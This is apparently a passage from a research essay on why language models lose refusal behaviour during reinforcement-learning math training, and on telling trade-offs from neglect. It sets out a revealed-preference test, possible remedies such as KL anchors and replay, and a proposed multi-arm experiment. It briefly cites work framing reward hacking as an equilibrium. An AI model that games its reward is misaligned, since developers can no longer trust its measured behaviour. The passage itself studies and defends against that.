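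A second argument starts from the fact that weights, computation and training steps are all finite. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes finite resources an axiom of the effort-budget model described earlier. But a finite resource is scarce only if the system would use more of it if more were available. In that model, every quality keeps improving with more effort, so the system always uses its whole budget. If refusing well took only a small, fixed amount of some resource, there could be enough left over for math.

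This reply doesn't fully account for training steps. Projection took 25 percent more steps in the two-weight model, and in the runs by Phan and colleagues, uniform replay seemed to take training away from reasoning. If "reachable" means reachable in the same number of steps, a small part of many losses that seem to be neglect becomes a trade-off. A developer who can train for somewhat longer would call the same losses neglect, so the classification depends on a stated limit on training steps. Capacity could also become scarce in a very small network or a very long run, and the experiments with four reasoning skills don't rule that out.

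The most flexible argument is that one can describe any outcome as if the model had allocated effort. Wang and Huang make this argument and propose a test. An experimenter would vary the model's token budget and the number of tokens each quality requires, then use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition from economics, to check whether the model's choices fit a consistent set of preferences.

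Suppose that a model has a budget of 10, and that each unit of checking uses 1 and each unit of explanation uses 2. The model chooses 2 units of checking and 4 of explanation, although 4 of checking and 2 of explanation would have used only 8. When the two rates are swapped, it chooses 4 of checking and 2 of explanation, although its first choice would now use only 8. The model chooses each combination when the other would use less of the budget, so no consistent preference for more of both can explain the choices.

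A model that always used its whole budget on checking would pass this test, whether it had dropped explanations because they competed with checking or because its style had drifted. The test therefore can't distinguish a trade-off from neglect. The as-if description becomes informative when it predicts that restoring explanations will reduce something else, as it must if the budget is fully used. An anchor that restores explanations without reducing anything else contradicts that prediction. A defender of the description could reply that the anchor drew on some unused resource. No single experiment can rule this out, but if it is true, the original loss of explanations was unnecessary.

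### Choosing a remedy

A trade-off calls for weaker incentives or separate tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. The math model's developer could stop training earlier, lower the weight of the accuracy reward, or have a second model write the explanations. Where the reward itself creates the trade-off, as it does for admitting ignorance, the developer can change the reward.

A light anchor is the appropriate fix for neglect, such as a few replayed prompts or a KL penalty on requests that the starting model refuses. Weakening the math incentive would also slow the loss of refusals, but it would reduce accuracy unnecessarily, because the refusals didn't conflict with accuracy. A developer who mistook a trade-off for neglect would keep strengthening the anchor, and each increase would reduce accuracy.

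When the cause is unknown, it makes sense to try the anchor first, because it takes little effort and shows how much of the loss a developer can avoid. The developer then needs to weaken incentives only for the part of the loss that the anchor can't reverse without lowering reward.

### A decisive experiment

Refusal during math training suits a direct test because the reward never scores it. All runs should start from the same weights, which removes the main weakness of the comparison between the web and safety branches. They should also use the same math prompts and number of steps, so that an anchor doesn't replace any math training. A pilot run would have to confirm that math training reduces the chosen model's refusals at all, since it might not if the model was thoroughly pretrained.

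| Arm | Added to GRPO on math | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Measure the loss |
| Anchored, at four strengths | KL penalty on harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous | Measure the price of keeping refusals |
| Placebo | The same penalty on an equal number of unrelated prompts | Check whether any additional penalty would help |
| Known trade-off | The same penalty on answerable problems where the starting model abstains | Check that the experiment can detect a price |

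The penalty should measure the divergence between the models on responses sampled from the starting model, because divergence measured this way keeps growing as refusals become rare.

The experimenter can calculate in advance how much accuracy the last arm should lose. If the starting model abstains on a fifth of the test problems and its guesses on them would be right 10 percent of the time, keeping those abstentions must lower accuracy by 2 points compared with guessing. An experiment that found no loss in this arm would be too insensitive to show that keeping refusals doesn't reduce accuracy.

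In the arithmetic runs by Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions was at most 0.5 points. With similar variation, eight runs per setting would measure the difference in accuracy between two settings to within about half a point. The seven settings would require 56 runs, which is a reason to begin with a small model.

The harmful test requests should come from different sources than those in the anchor, and judges should rate how harmful the responses are as well as whether the model refused. A separate set of harmless requests would show whether the model kept its refusals by refusing too much. The experimenter should compare the arms at equal accuracy as well as at equal step counts, because the anchor might only slow learning.

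After the ordinary runs finish, the trained models could be briefly distilled from the starting model to try to restore their refusals. Some of these runs should also continue well past the point where accuracy levels off, to see whether refusals keep disappearing.

If an anchored model kept nearly all its refusals and its accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary model's, the loss would be neglect for practical purposes. If the placebo worked equally well, the anchor would not need to target refusals. If every anchor strong enough to preserve refusals reduced accuracy, the loss might be a trade-off, but the anchor might also be a poor method. Gradient projection, replay and weight averaging would then be worth testing from the same starting weights. If they all reduced accuracy by a similar amount, and the reduction was smaller in larger models, a shortage of capacity would become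 a plausible explanation.
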